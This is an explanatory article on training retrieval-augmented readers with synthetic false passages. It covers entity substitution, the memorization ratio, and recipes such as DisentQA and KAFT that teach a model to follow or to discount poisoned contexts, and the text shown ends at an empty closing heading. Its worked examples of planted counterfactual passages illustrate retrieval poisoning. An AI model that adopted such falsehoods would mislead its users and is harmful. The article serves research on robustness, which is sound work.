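# Synthetic false passages as training data for retrieval-augmented readers

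## How a poisoned training context is put together

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model called the reader answers questions from passages that a search component fetches for each question. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) notes that this lets the model answer questions about matters that its training never covered, or that have changed since, but requires extra storage and computation. It also makes the model depend on the quality of the passages. Web pages can be outdated, mistaken or deliberately false, and a reader that takes its answer from such a page repeats the error.

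One way to make a reader more resistant to false passages is to include them in its training. The trainers take a question with a known answer, gather passages for it, make some of them false, and adjust the model until it gives the answers they want. The context is the whole set of passages the reader receives with one question. It is poisoned if at least one passage is false, whether by accident, malice or design. If the training works, the reader develops learned skepticism, a tendency to discount passages that appear false even when no external trust score marks them.

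### Retriever and reader

The search component, or retriever, works first. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, took the English Wikipedia as it stood on 20 December 2018 and cut it into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. One neural network turns every passage into a list of 768 numbers (a vector), and does so once, in advance. A second network does the same to each incoming question. The retriever then scores a passage p for a question q by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products:

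sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

E_Q and E_P are the two networks. The k highest-scoring passages go to the reader, where k may be five or a hundred depending on the system.

Training raises the retriever's score for a question paired with a passage that answers it, and lowers the score for the same question paired with other passages. The score doesn't measure whether a passage is true. If someone changes one name in a 100-word passage, the passage keeps its subject and nearly all of its wording, so its vector should barely change and the retriever will probably still rank it near the top.

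The reader in this system answers with a stretch of text copied from one of the passages. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) instead joined the question and a passage into one text and had a model write an answer from it. Such a model can produce an answer that appears in none of its passages.

Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training and can recall without any passage. The name comes from the model's parameters, the hundreds of millions or billions of numbers set during training. To illustrate this, Lewis and colleagues gave their generator the opening words "The Sun" with no passage, and it completed the title of Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises*. Their system's other source of knowledge was a Wikipedia index, which they could replace with a newer one without retraining.

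A reader may repeat a false passage, even one that contradicts something it can recall, partly because of how it is ordinarily trained. It gets a question, some retrieved passages and the correct answer, and it learns to copy the answer from any passage that contains it and to ignore passages that are off the point. *Why So Gullible?* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) traces the weakness to the assumption behind most retrieval-augmented models that a passage is either relevant or irrelevant. A false passage about the right song is both relevant and wrong, and ordinary training gives the reader little practice with such passages.

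The other part is harder to train away because it is the purpose of retrieval. People attach a retriever to a model so that fresh text can override stale parametric knowledge. A reader that rejected every passage in conflict with its parametric knowledge would resist falsehoods well but could not answer questions about last week's news. A correct update and a fabrication can look the same to the reader, since both contradict the answer it would otherwise have given.

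### The Pink Floyd question

*RbFT* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2025), short for robust fine-tuning, is a recipe that trains on several kinds of defective passage at once. The paper explains those defects using the question "Which album features the song 'Time' by Pink Floyd?", whose correct answer is *The Dark Side of the Moon*. The four passages a builder needs could read as follows, each cut to a couple of sentences.

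- True passage: "Time" is a Pink Floyd song with words by Roger Waters. It is the fourth track on the band's eighth album, *The Dark Side of the Moon*, which came out in 1973.
- Noisy passage: Pink Floyd formed in London in 1965. David Gilmour joined as guitarist in 1967, and Syd Barrett left the following year.
- Irrelevant passage: Nirvana formed in Aberdeen, Washington, in 1987. Kurt Cobain sang and played guitar, and Krist Novoselic played bass.
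- Counterfactual passage: "Time" is a Pink Floyd song with words by Roger Waters. It is the fourth track on the band's eighth album, *Wish You Were Here*, which came out in 1973.

The noisy passage is on the question's subject but does not contain the answer. The irrelevant passage has no connection with the question. Here it concerns Nirvana, which is at least a rock band, but a randomly drawn passage is usually much less related. For a question about two airports, Tu and colleagues give their reader one passage on a baseball pitcher and another on farming in Paraguay. The counterfactual passage is on the right subject but states a false answer. It is the only one of the four that contains a wrong album title in exactly the form the question asks for.

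The builder finishes a training example by putting the chosen passages in a numbered list, adding an instruction to answer from them, appending the question, and attaching the answer the reader should give. A training set consists of thousands of these examples. To make them, the builder must decide how to produce the false passage, what to put beside it and how often, and which answer to reward.

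The counterfactual passage above came from the simplest method, entity substitution, which replaces the correct answer in a true passage with another name, date, number, place or organisation. Software can do this without understanding the text. Hong and colleagues describe the usual rule, which is to find the answer and replace it with a random name of the same type, so that Michael Jordan becomes Kobe Bryant. If the answer is an album, a title drawn at random from a list might belong to something else.

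Substitution also leaves details that don't fit the new answer. *Wish You Were Here* was Pink Floyd's ninth album and came out in 1975, but the altered passage still calls it their eighth and dates it to 1973, which anyone who knows the band's discography could notice. Such a mismatch is an artifact, a trace of how a synthetic passage was made, which a model can use to spot the passage without judging its truth. A language model can instead rewrite the whole passage around the wrong answer. A good rewriter would change "eighth" to "ninth" and 1973 to 1975, but rewriting takes more compute and may leave its own traces in the style. Some researchers also train the model that writes the passages, rewarding it for those that fool the reader.

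Next, the company that the false passage keeps. Suppose the retriever returns five passages. Tu and colleagues go through such a list and exchange passages for defective ones at random, with a fixed probability that they write as τ. This is the replacement rate. If each passage takes its chance independently, the number of exchanges varies from one training example to the next, and simple arithmetic gives the spread:

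| Replacement rate | Average number replaced, of five | Contexts left untouched | Contexts with all five replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 32.8% | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.03% | 32.8% |
| 1.0 | 5 | 0% | 100% |

The last column matters most. As long as a true passage remains, the passages disagree and the reader can compare them. When every passage is defective, the reader can find the right album only through its parametric knowledge. These cases require different abilities, and a training set at a rate of 0.8 contains many of both.

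The poisoning rate does not give the share of bad passages, because the retriever can also choose noisy ones. Even a context at rate zero may hold one or two. The effect of the false passages also depends on whether they agree with one another. If three of them name *Wish You Were Here*, that answer outnumbers the correct one given by two true passages, but if they name three different albums, the correct answer is still the most common.

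The last decision concerns the target answer, the answer that training rewards the reader for giving on a particular context. Training adjusts the model's parameters so as to raise

log p(y | q, D)

that is, the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the target answer y when it receives the question q and the context D. The formula is indifferent to whether y is true. With the counterfactual passage in the context, a builder can set y to *The Dark Side of the Moon*, and then copying the passage costs the reader. A builder can also set y to *Wish You Were Here*, and then copying pays, so that one and the same false passage can train a reader either to discount its context or to follow it. Other targets are possible, such as a refusal to answer, and some recipes add a separate exercise in which the reader or an attached classifier labels each passage as sound or defective.

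The effect of the target answer depends on the replacement rate. If all five passages in a context are defective and the target is the correct album, a model that learned the album in its original training practices recalling it despite the passages. But a model that never learned it is rewarded for producing a title that nothing in its input supports, which is uncomfortably close to training it to guess.

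### Exact match and the closed-book baseline

Most papers on this subject report exact match (EM), the percentage of questions for which the reader's answer equals a reference answer after light normalisation, which usually means converting both strings to lower case and removing punctuation and articles. For the Pink Floyd question, "the dark side of the moon." counts as a match, but "Dark Side of the Moon (1973)" does not, because of the year. Datasets often list several acceptable answers, and a match with any of them counts.

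Exact match is strict and easy to compute, but a reader that gives the false answer, *Wish You Were Here*, and one that responds that it cannot tell both score zero. A fall in exact match alone therefore doesn't show how often a reader adopted the false answer, so researchers have to count false answers separately.

An exact match score on poisoned contexts is also hard to interpret without a baseline. The usual baseline is the closed-book score, which the same model gets on the same questions without passages. (Tu and colleagues label it "No RAG", and Hong and colleagues label it "Parametric".) If a model scores 30 closed-book and 20 on poisoned contexts, the passages have lowered its score by ten points, and its user would do better to switch the retriever off. If robust training then raises the score from 20 to 30, the reader could have achieved this by ignoring its passages altogether.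 Only a score above the baseline gives some reason to think that the reader is picking out the good passages from the bad, and even then the training itself may have taught the model new facts, which would raise its closed-book score too.

A third measurement checks whether the reader has become too skeptical by testing it on contexts with no planted defects. An overly skeptical reader will miss questions that it used to get right.

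### The question sets

Five question datasets recur in the experiments. Natural Questions consists of real Google search queries, with answers that annotators marked in Wikipedia articles. TriviaQA contains trivia questions and answers scraped from the web. HotpotQA contains multi-hop questions, which need facts from more than one place, such as the release year of the album that features "Time". PopQA covers people, places and works from the famous to the obscure, and *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) used it to study how a model balances its parametric knowledge against retrieved text. NewsQA pairs CNN news articles with questions that crowdworkers wrote about them.

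Four of the five datasets pair their questions with passages from Wikipedia, which has an even tone and fairly reliable facts. This makes it convenient for building counterfactual passages, which start from a true passage and a known answer.

### Whether the doubt carries over

Name-swapping also puts the falsehood exactly where the answer used to be, in an otherwise sober encyclopedia paragraph. Someone who wants to deceive people writes the whole page to that end, invents supporting detail, and may publish the same claim in many places. On an out-of-date page, everything may once have been true. Hong and colleagues had a language model write their later falsehoods to avoid the crude traces of name-swapping, but they concede that such data "can still be deemed synthetic and artifactual".

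A reader that does well on poisoned contexts may have learned to weigh passages against each other and against its parametric knowledge. It may instead have learned to detect artifacts of the method used to build the contexts, or to give all passages less weight. Exact-match scores on test contexts built the same way cannot distinguish these possibilities, which would lead to very different behaviour on a page that a person wrote to mislead, and on a page that contradicts the model because the world has changed. Each recipe therefore needs a separate test of whether doubt learned from, for example, swapped album titles transfers to falsehoods that were not made for training.

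## Swapping the answer inside a true passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated entity substitution in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, and later researchers used the procedure in their own experiments. The problem they addressed was nearly the opposite of the one behind learned skepticism. Readers at the time often answered from parametric knowledge even when the passage gave a different answer, which defeats the purpose of retrieval. Longpre and colleagues used false passages to test for this. When a passage agrees with what the model already knows, nobody can tell which of the two the answer came from, but when the passage gives a different answer, the model's response shows which one it used.

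### From Germany to Taiwan

The procedure starts from a question q, its correct answer a, and a passage c that contains a. It turns them into a second example:

(q, a, c) → (q, a′, c′)

The question stays the same. The substitute a′ replaces every occurrence of the original answer a in the passage, producing a new passage c′, and a′ becomes the answer counted as correct.

Longpre and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Who did US fight in world war 1?" In the original passage, the United States declares war on Germany on 6 April 1917, and the altered version replaces Germany with Taiwan. In the longer version on their conference poster, the substitution also changes a later sentence about Germany. If the software changed only the first mention, the passage would support both answers. Given the Taiwan passage, the reader still answered Germany.

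Two programs locate the answer. A named-entity recogniser from the software library spaCy marks the names, dates and numbers in a text and labels each by type. An entity linker then matches the name to its entry in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia that also lists the entity's other names. Longpre and colleagues keep a question only if its answer is a person, a date, a number, an organisation or a location.

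### Four ways to choose the substitute

The choice of a′ depends on what the experimenter wants to find out. Longpre and colleagues define four policies for choosing it and illustrate each with the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?" and a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates.

| Policy | Where the substitute comes from | Guard in the altered passage | Fluent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
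| None (original passage) | | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Corpus substitution | Random answer of the same type from the same dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Type-swap substitution | Random answer of a different type from the same dataset | The United Nations | 16% | |
| Popularity substitution | Random Wikidata entity of the same type, within a chosen range of Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
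| Alias substitution | Another Wikidata name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |

Corpus substitution is the standard policy, and the training experiment uses it. Type swaps are deliberately absurd and test whether a reader rejects a nonsensical answer. Popularity substitution tests whether a reader is more likely to adopt a famous name than an obscure one. Alias substitution keeps the passage true by using another name for the same answer, such as Saint Peter for Simon Peter, so it measures how much a change of wording alone affects the reader.

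For the last two columns, Longpre and colleagues themselves graded 80 to 100 Natural Questions examples per row. For fluency, they judged whether the substitute fit grammatically. For correctness, they read the question with the altered passage, highlighted the words that answered the question, and compared them with the substitute. They skipped the correctness test for type swaps, where it makes little sense.

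Original passages scored only 91% on correctness, so people disagree with the dataset's own answer about one time in eleven even before any swap. Corpus substitution scored 82%, a modest loss by comparison, and with at most 100 examples per row, that gap is about the smallest the test can detect. The fall in fluency from 98% to 84% is clearer. Someone training a reader can still expect nearly one corpus-substituted example in five to have a target answer that a careful person reading the passage would not give. Often the rest of the passage no longer fits the new answer, which neither grade measures.

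### The memorization ratio

Longpre and colleagues built their main readers from T5, a text-generating model from Google. They trained these readers on Natural Questions, giving them only the passage that the retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues ranked first for each question. For the tests, they bypassed the retriever and gave the readers the passage that the dataset's annotators had matched to the question, first in its original form and then with the answer swapped.

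They counted only the questions that the reader answered correctly from the original passage. On the altered passage it can then give the original answer, the substitute, or something else. If p_o is the share of original answers and p_s the share of substitutes, the memorization ratio is

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

For one group of questions, the reader gave the original answer 17% of the time and the substitute 47% of the time. The ratio is 17 / (17 + 47), or about 27%. It excludes the other 36% of answers, which matched neither.

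That omission makes the number easy to misread. The poster by Longpre and colleagues describes a ratio of 29.5 as the reader repeating the original answer 29.5% of the time, but their paper reports that original answers made up at most 20% of responses on Natural Questions. The ratio covers only cases where the reader gave one of the two answers.

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) identifies another limit. A low ratio can mean either that the reader follows its passage or that it never knew the original answer. Counting only questions the reader originally answered correctly doesn't remove the ambiguity, because it can copy those answers from the original passage.

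This probably affects one of the main results. Many test questions in Natural Questions share an answer with a training question, so Longpre and colleagues split the test set by whether the answer appeared in training. The ratio was 27.1 for seen answers and 1.5 for unseen ones, perhaps because the reader had little to recall for unseen answers. By contrast, a reader trained on NewsQA gave the original answer up to 75% of the time on altered passages.

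Longpre and colleagues sampled 40 answers that matched neither the original answer nor the substitute under corpus substitution. In 12.5% of them, the reader gave a variant of the substitute that exact match rejected, such as "Amsterdam" for New Amsterdam. In another 12.5%, it found a different correct answer in the passage. In 47.5%, it made up an answer. For example, one altered passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", but when asked what the phrase means, the reader answered "the oiled bird". The correct answer is "the crazy chicken".

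Alias substitution also produced these stray answers at least 15% of the time, even though nothing in the passage was false. Some of the damage from a swap therefore comes from the changed wording, and an experimenter who attributes all of it to the conflict will overstate the conflict's effect.

### What made readers hold on to their memory

Longpre and colleagues trained T5 readers with 60 million, 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, and the ratio rose steeply with model size. On training questions, and on test questions with seen answers, it climbed from below 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest, with no sign of levelling off. On test questions with unseen answers, it rose only for the largest models. A bigger model can store more answers from its training questions, which would explain both patterns.

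Better retrieval during training, by contrast, lowered the ratio. To vary retrieval quality, they trained readers on passages from further down the retriever's ranking and on passages from an older keyword-based retriever. The less often the training passages contained the answer, the higher the ratio. When a passage lacks the answer, the reader can lower its training error only by storing the answer in its parameters, and it continues to rely on them during the test. Training on passages known to contain the answer also lowered the ratio, but people have to find those passages by hand.

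With type swaps, the ratio depended on the type of the original answer. When the original was a date or number and the substitute was a name, the reader gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those it had trained on. When the original was a name, the reader was more likely to accept the substitute. On unseen answers, the ratio was low for every type swap. Longpre and colleagues suggest that such readers may be inadvertently and partly protected against planted misinformation that is obviously false. This protection would cover only what the reader had memorised.

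They also sorted Wikidata's people into five groups by monthly page views and, for questions about people, swapped in a name from each group. The more famous the substitute, the more often the reader adopted it, though again mainly on familiar questions.

They also tried a reader that can only copy a stretch of text from its passage. Its memorization ratio was negligible because the original answer no longer appeared in the passage. But it gave other wrong answers on at least 15% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and on 27% for NewsQA.

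### Training on the altered passages

The training experiment used the same swaps to correct the habit. Longpre and colleagues took the Natural Questions training set with its retrieved passages and added a corpus-substituted copy of every passage that contained a correct answer they could swap. The copies increased the size of the set by 25%, so they made up a fifth of the enlarged set. The target answer for each copy was the substitute.

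The training set now contains some questions twice. For example, one question appears with a passage about war with Germany and the target "Germany", and again with a passage about war with Taiwan and the target "Taiwan". A reader that answers "Germany" from memory gets the second example wrong, while a reader that copies from its passage gets both right. Training therefore favours copying whenever the passage contains an answer of the right type.

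The results below are as the published version by Longpre and colleagues gives them. Exact match here is the score on unaltered passages.

| Test questions | Memorization ratio, before → after | Exact match, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, training set | 29.5 → 2.6 | 70.9 → 64.9 |
| Natural Questions, answers seen in training | 27.1 → 1.9 | 62.7 → 64.2 |
| Natural Questions, answers not seen in training | 1.5 → 0.0 | 32.9 → 40.0 |
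| NewsQA | 9.3 → 0.6 | 21.4 → 25.8 |

The ratio fell close to zero everywhere. Exact match rose by 7.1 points on unseen answers and by 4.4 on NewsQA, which the reader had never trained on. It fell by 6.0 points on the training questions (the paper prints this as 5.0). The drop is roughly what one would expect if some of the 70.9 had come from reciting stored answers, which helps only on questions the reader has seen before. The gains on new questions matter more because users ask new questions. Still, a score of 40.0 is poor for a reader whose passage contains the answer.

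It is less certain how much of the gain came from the falsehoods. Every added copy contains its own target answer, but only about half of the ordinary retrieved passages contain theirs. Adding the copies therefore raised the share of training passages that contained their target answer, and Longpre and colleagues had already shown in their retrieval experiment that this alone lowers the ratio. They report no comparison run with the same number of extra true passages, which would have separated the two effects.

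The training was meant to make the reader rely on the passage, but the result in the first row is alarming for someone worried about misinformation. On altered passages where the reader gave either the original or the substitute answer, training raised the share of false answers from about 70% to 97%. This happened because the substitute was the target answer. Training on the same passages with the original answer as the target would reward doubting the passage. Longpre and colleagues give no figures for type swaps after training, so it is unknown whether the accidental protection against nonsense survived.

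### More passages and better substitutes

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, objected that few real systems give their reader a single passage. They repeated the test with Fusion-in-Decoder, a T5-based reader that processes each passage separately alongside the question and then writes one answer from all of them. They swapped the answer in every retrieved passage that mentioned it. On Natural Questions, the memorization ratio was 14.1 for a reader trained and tested with one passage and 3.6 for a reader trained and tested with a hundred. On TriviaQA it fell from 34.8 to 8.5. A hundred retrieved passages for a Natural Questions query include the answer nearly 90% of the time, so a reader trained on them seldom needs to memorize it. With a strong retriever, much of the reader's tendency to repeat memorized answers disappears without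 any altered training data.

Memory came back into play when the passages disagreed. When Chen and colleagues altered a random half of the passages that contained the answer, the reader gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25% on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA the figures were 59% and 15%. Neither answer had more passages behind it, so they conclude that the reader breaks the tie with parametric knowledge. (An altered passage also fits its surroundings less well, which could tip the balance the same way.)

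Altering a random quarter of the passages changed the reader's answer in 8% of cases, while altering the top-ranked quarter changed it in about 30%. One false passage at the top of the list can apparently do more harm than several lower down.

Chen and colleagues then asked whether corpus substitution picks poor substitutes. Matching on type alone can produce strange results. In one altered example, the Lions' Thanksgiving opponent became "Heartbreak Hotel". To get more believable substitutes, they used two datasets that add alternative answers to Natural Questions. AmbigQA lists answers that are right under a different reading of the question, and SituatedQA lists answers that are right at a different date. The table gives the percentage of original and substitute answers on each dataset's questions, first with a random same-type name and then with the dataset's alternative.

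| Answer-bearing passages altered | AmbigQA questions, random name | AmbigQA questions, alternative answer | SituatedQA questions, random name | SituatedQA questions, alternative answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.8 original, 24.7 substitute | 51.1 original, 27.7 substitute | 55.8 original, 16.3 substitute | 56.4 original, 25.5 substitute |
| 75% | 27.9 original, 43.0 substitute | 25.2 original, 46.2 substitute | 46.5 original, 14.0 substitute | 38.2 original, 43.6 substitute |
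| 100% | 2.4 original, 65.3 substitute | 5.8 original, 63.2 substitute | 4.7 original, 39.5 substitute | 14.6 original, 58.2 substitute |

When every passage was altered, the reader returned the original answer more often if the substitute was more believable. Chen and colleagues call this surprising. A believable substitute ought to be easier to accept. In their main text, though, they say the reader is less biased towards the original answer when the alternative is realistic, and the 75% row supports that.

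On SituatedQA, with every passage altered, the share of answers that matched neither the substitute nor the reader's memorized answer fell from 56% with random names to 27% with believable ones. A believable substitute seems to disrupt the reader less, and the reader gives both the substitute and the memorized answer more often.

Chen and colleagues trace the recalled answers to questions whose answers had appeared in training, since the ratio on unseen answers was close to zero. They add that seen answers are more common in SituatedQA and AmbigQA than in Natural Questions as a whole (86%). Their own counts support this for SituatedQA (95%) but not for AmbigQA (78%), so it can't be the full explanation. The SituatedQA result also rests on only 55 questions, so its 14.6% represents eight of them. The rise in original answers is worth knowing about, but the evidence is too thin to base a training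 recipe on.

All these readers belong to the T5 generation, and Chen and colleagues warn that memorization would not stay rare in models with much richer parametric knowledge. *MemoReason* (2026) tests newer models, though more narrowly, on 400 questions whose correct answer stays the same when names and numbers in the documents change. Much like alias substitution, this measures the effect of the changes without making the passage contradict the answer a model has memorized. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, scored 58.3% on the factual documents, 54.5% with the names replaced and 53.7% with names and values both replaced. A version of the same model trained to reason at length went from 74.5% to 71.7% under full replacement, a drop within the margin of error. The newer models lose little accuracy when only names change, but these results don't show whether they follow a passage that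 contradicts their parametric knowledge.

### Questions that a swap cannot alter

Swapping works only when the answer is a name, date or number that appears in the passage. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), with the same aim as Longpre and colleagues, ran entity substitution over 174,640 question-answer pairs from TriviaQA and from SQuAD, a set of reading questions on Wikipedia paragraphs, and produced 99,094 altered examples. Of the 43.3% of pairs that were lost, 64% failed because the recogniser found no entity matching the answer, which was a descriptive phrase, a common noun, or a plain yes or no. This happened to about 35% of all SQuAD pairs and 20% of TriviaQA pairs.

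Widening the list of types brings back some of these questions. The answer to the Pink Floyd question, *The Dark Side of the Moon*, fits none of the five types that Longpre and colleagues keep or the eight that Ju and colleagues use, because neither list includes titles of works. The album's release year would qualify. No list of types will help with a question about why the band replaced Syd Barrett, or whether a drug is safe in pregnancy. The method can make passages that are wrong about who, when, where and how many, but false explanations and false advice have to be written another way.

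Chen and colleagues changed the claim around the answer instead of the answer itself. They altered the verb, so that a passage stating that the 1995 Bills won their division now stated that they did not. When they negated every sentence that contained the answer in all hundred passages, the reader still returned the original answer 71% of the time. With other edits, such as "might win" and "will win", that rate was 84% or more. A reader of this kind largely picks a phrase of the right type near the right words. An entity swap supplies such a phrase, so the reader easily adopts the false answer.

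## The same false passage can teach trust or doubt

Longpre and colleagues set the substitute as the target answer, and their readers learned to follow altered passages almost every time. A trainer who wants the opposite result can keep the same passages and make the original answer the target. For example, suppose the question is "What country shares borders with both Belarus and Romania?" and software has changed "Ukraine" to "Brazil" in the passage, so that Brazil now borders Poland, Hungary, Russia and four other countries. Training with "Brazil" as the target rewards copying, while training with "Ukraine" rewards recalling the answer or working it out from the list of neighbours, which the swap left unchanged.

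In 2022, two teams independently built training recipes around this choice. One had the reader give both answers at once, and the other gave it an order of priority for its sources.

### DisentQA: one answer from the passage, one from memory

Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, use the Ukraine example to explain a reader that gives two labelled answers in one reply: a contextual answer, which should come from the passage, and a parametric answer, which should come from memory. They started with 85,540 Natural Questions examples, each with a passage that annotators had matched to the question, and derived three more kinds of example from them. There are fewer examples with false passages because they made those passages by corpus substitution, which doesn't work for every question.

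| Passage given to the reader | Training examples | Contextual target | Parametric target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Ukraine) | 85,540 | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Altered (Brazil) | 30,653 | Brazil | Ukraine |
| None | 85,540 | unanswerable | Ukraine |
| Random (on a Hindu epic) | 85,540 | unanswerable | Ukraine |

False passages make up about 11% of the set. Each one rewards copying in the first answer and discounting the passage in the second.

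Aharoni and colleagues also trained readers on only some of the kinds of example, to see what each kind contributes. Most of these readers gave only a contextual answer. These are the exact match scores for the contextual answers of T5 readers with 11 billion parameters on 1,365 test questions. On altered passages, the substitute answer counts as correct.

| Training examples | Original passage | Altered passage | "Unanswerable" on a random passage |
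|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 79.3 | 66.8 | |
| Original and altered | 80.7 | 79.6 | |
| Original, none and random | 80.8 | 69.3 | 27.7 |
| All four | 78.3 | 85.0 | 99.3 |
| All four, two answers | 78.1 | 84.9 | 99.5 |

The last column is surprising because a reader trained on 85,540 random passages still failed to recognise most random passages in the test. Adding false passages to the training data almost eliminated these failures. Aharoni and colleagues looked at the two-answer version of the reader trained without false passages. Whenever it failed to abstain, its two answers were the same, and they conclude that it was often copying its parametric answer into the contextual slot. Without false passages, the two targets never contain different answers, so nothing in training penalises this copying.

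The parametric answers show how well the reader learned to doubt the passage. Given an altered passage, the full two-answer reader produced the original answer 44.7% of the time, compared with 31.1% when it had no passage and 27.7% for a separate closed-book reader. A reader relying only on memory should score the same with any passage or none. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the two-answer reader picks up hints from the altered text, such as the list of Ukraine's neighbours. A passage written to deceive would probably contain fewer hints. Much of the remaining accuracy comes from repeating answers seen in training, as the score falls from 44.7% to 12.7% on questions whose answers never appeared there.

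The two answers agreed 93.6% of the time on original passages and 18.5% on altered ones, yet the reader could recall fewer than a third of the answers without help. If it told true passages from false ones only by checking them against memory, it would have treated the two kinds alike on most questions, so it must have used something else. It may have found some claims implausible (one altered passage has the actor Freddie Highmore walking on the moon in 1969), or it may have noticed artifacts of the swap. Aharoni and colleagues raise the second possibility because the reader scored higher on altered passages than on original ones, but they consider it a minor limitation. Given the agreement figures, it looks less minor if the doubt is meant to carry over to other falsehoods.

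The reader also sometimes failed to keep the two answers separate. When the software replaced Sigmund Freud with Robert Remak, the reader named Remak as the founder of psychoanalysis in both answers. When the software put Ben Savage in *Pirates of the Caribbean*, the reader gave Johnny Depp as both answers.

### KAFT: the passage first, memory second

*Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) uses knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT) to train a model to give a single answer, chosen by a fixed rule. The model should prefer a relevant passage to its parametric knowledge, and its parametric knowledge to an irrelevant passage. A passage is relevant if it entails an answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true.

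The targets follow from the rule. The list below gives them with each kind's approximate share of training, computed from the paper's sampling weights for its four question sets.

| Passage | Share of training | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| True and relevant | 49% | The correct answer, marked "from context" |
| Counterfactual | 5% | The false answer, marked "from context" |
| Irrelevant, or none | 46% | The model's own closed-book answer, marked as such a case |

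In the last row, where the passage is irrelevant, the training target is unusual. Before training, Li and colleagues ask the model each question with no passage, and they use whatever it answers, right or wrong, as the target. Rewarding the correct answer instead would often train the model to guess. The drawback is that they have to build a new training set for every model.

A T5 model, asked to play "a game of writing fake answers," wrote the false answers that were swapped into the counterfactual passages. In a passage on the end of the Warsaw Pact, the false version puts the final meeting in Russia instead of Hungary.

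Li and colleagues tested both parts of the rule. To measure what they call controllability, they chose questions that all five of their pretrained models answered correctly without a passage, added a counterfactual passage, and counted how often the reader gave its false answer. To measure robustness, they supplied passages that were on topic but did not answer the question, and counted how often the reader avoided taking an answer from them. They tested T5 models and Google's PaLM models. On the largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, KAFT scored 24 times higher than ordinary fine-tuning on controllability and 6 times higher on robustness.

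Ordinary fine-tuning here means training the reader to give the correct answer whatever the passage contains. Longpre and colleagues had already found that readers trained this way on poorly retrieved passages rely on memory instead. Li and colleagues measured the effect by cleaning the training data in stages, without adding any false passages. The figures are the percentage of test questions on which the reader adopted the false answer.

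| Training data, no false passages | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer always the target | 15% | 37% |
| KAFT targets, loose test of relevance | 20% | 51% |
| KAFT targets, stricter test of relevance | 33% | 54% |
| As above, without the noisiest question set | 52% | 69% |

The ordinarily trained reader in the first row resists false passages because it is inattentive, though someone worried about misinformation might still prefer it. Li and colleagues asked their readers which group Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters belonged to, with a passage that put them in the Rolling Stones. The ordinarily trained reader ignored the passage's answer and said Pink Floyd. Asked how British art had survived in Normandy, with a passage about Norman art in Britain, it copied "stonework or metalwork" from the passage, which didn't answer the question. The KAFT reader, as its training intended,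 answered "The Rolling Stones (from context)" to the first question and set aside the Norman passage in the second.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that some passages deserve less trust than the model's parametric knowledge. As future work, they propose a longer ranking that places this knowledge above some relevant sources and below others, which would require someone to rank the sources.

Like Longpre and colleagues, they found that larger models were more likely to ignore a conflicting passage. That may no longer hold in general. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested the Qwen3 family of base models with misleading rules and worked examples in the prompt, and found that larger models resisted them less. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a much more capable model, gave the answer that matches reality only 13.56% of the time. Most of the effect came from the worked examples, so the result may not apply to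 retrieved passages, but trainers can't count on a large model to resist a false passage.

### Why train trust, and why train doubt

People who train readers to follow the passage usually call the goal faithfulness. Li and colleagues note that retraining a model whenever a fact changes is too expensive, and that editing one fact in its parameters can disturb others. Retrieving a short passage with the new fact avoids both problems, provided the reader follows it. The case for faithfulness is stronger for private documents, such as a customer's contract, because the model has not been trained on them and the text is correct where it conflicts with what the model learned from similar documents.

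Ju and colleagues also treat falsehoods in training as a way to make the reader depend on its passage. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) adds that fine-tuning on questions a model can already answer strengthens its reliance on memory, so the training recipe includes counterfactual examples to counter this.

The argument for doubt starts from what the user wants, which is a correct answer. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) calls the goal situated faithfulness, meaning that the reader answers correctly whether its passage is right or wrong. The score is the average of two accuracies:

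SF = (Acc_t + Acc_f) / 2

Acc_t is the accuracy with correct passages and Acc_f the accuracy with incorrect ones. A perfect reader could reach 100% on Acc_t, but Acc_f can't exceed the model's closed-book accuracy, because a wrong passage doesn't help the model answer a question it couldn't already answer. If closed-book accuracy is 60%, the highest possible SF is 80%. A reader that always follows its passage gets at most 50%, while one that ignores every passage gets about 60%.

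The formula gives correct and incorrect passages equal weight, as if half of everything retrieved were false. Suppose instead that a share f of passages gives a false answer and the rest give the correct one. A reader that always follows is right 1 − f of the time. A reader that always recalls is right m of the time, where m is its closed-book accuracy. Following is therefore the better policy as long as

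f < 1 − m

With m at 60%, recall does better only if more than 40% of passages are false. For last week's news or a private contract, m is close to zero, so following the passage is better almost regardless of f. For famous facts, m is close to one, so recall is better even when only a small share of passages are false. The two camps mostly have different kinds of question in mind. A reader that could distinguish them would do better than either policy, but training on either target answer alone doesn't teach it to do so.

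### Recent faithfulness training

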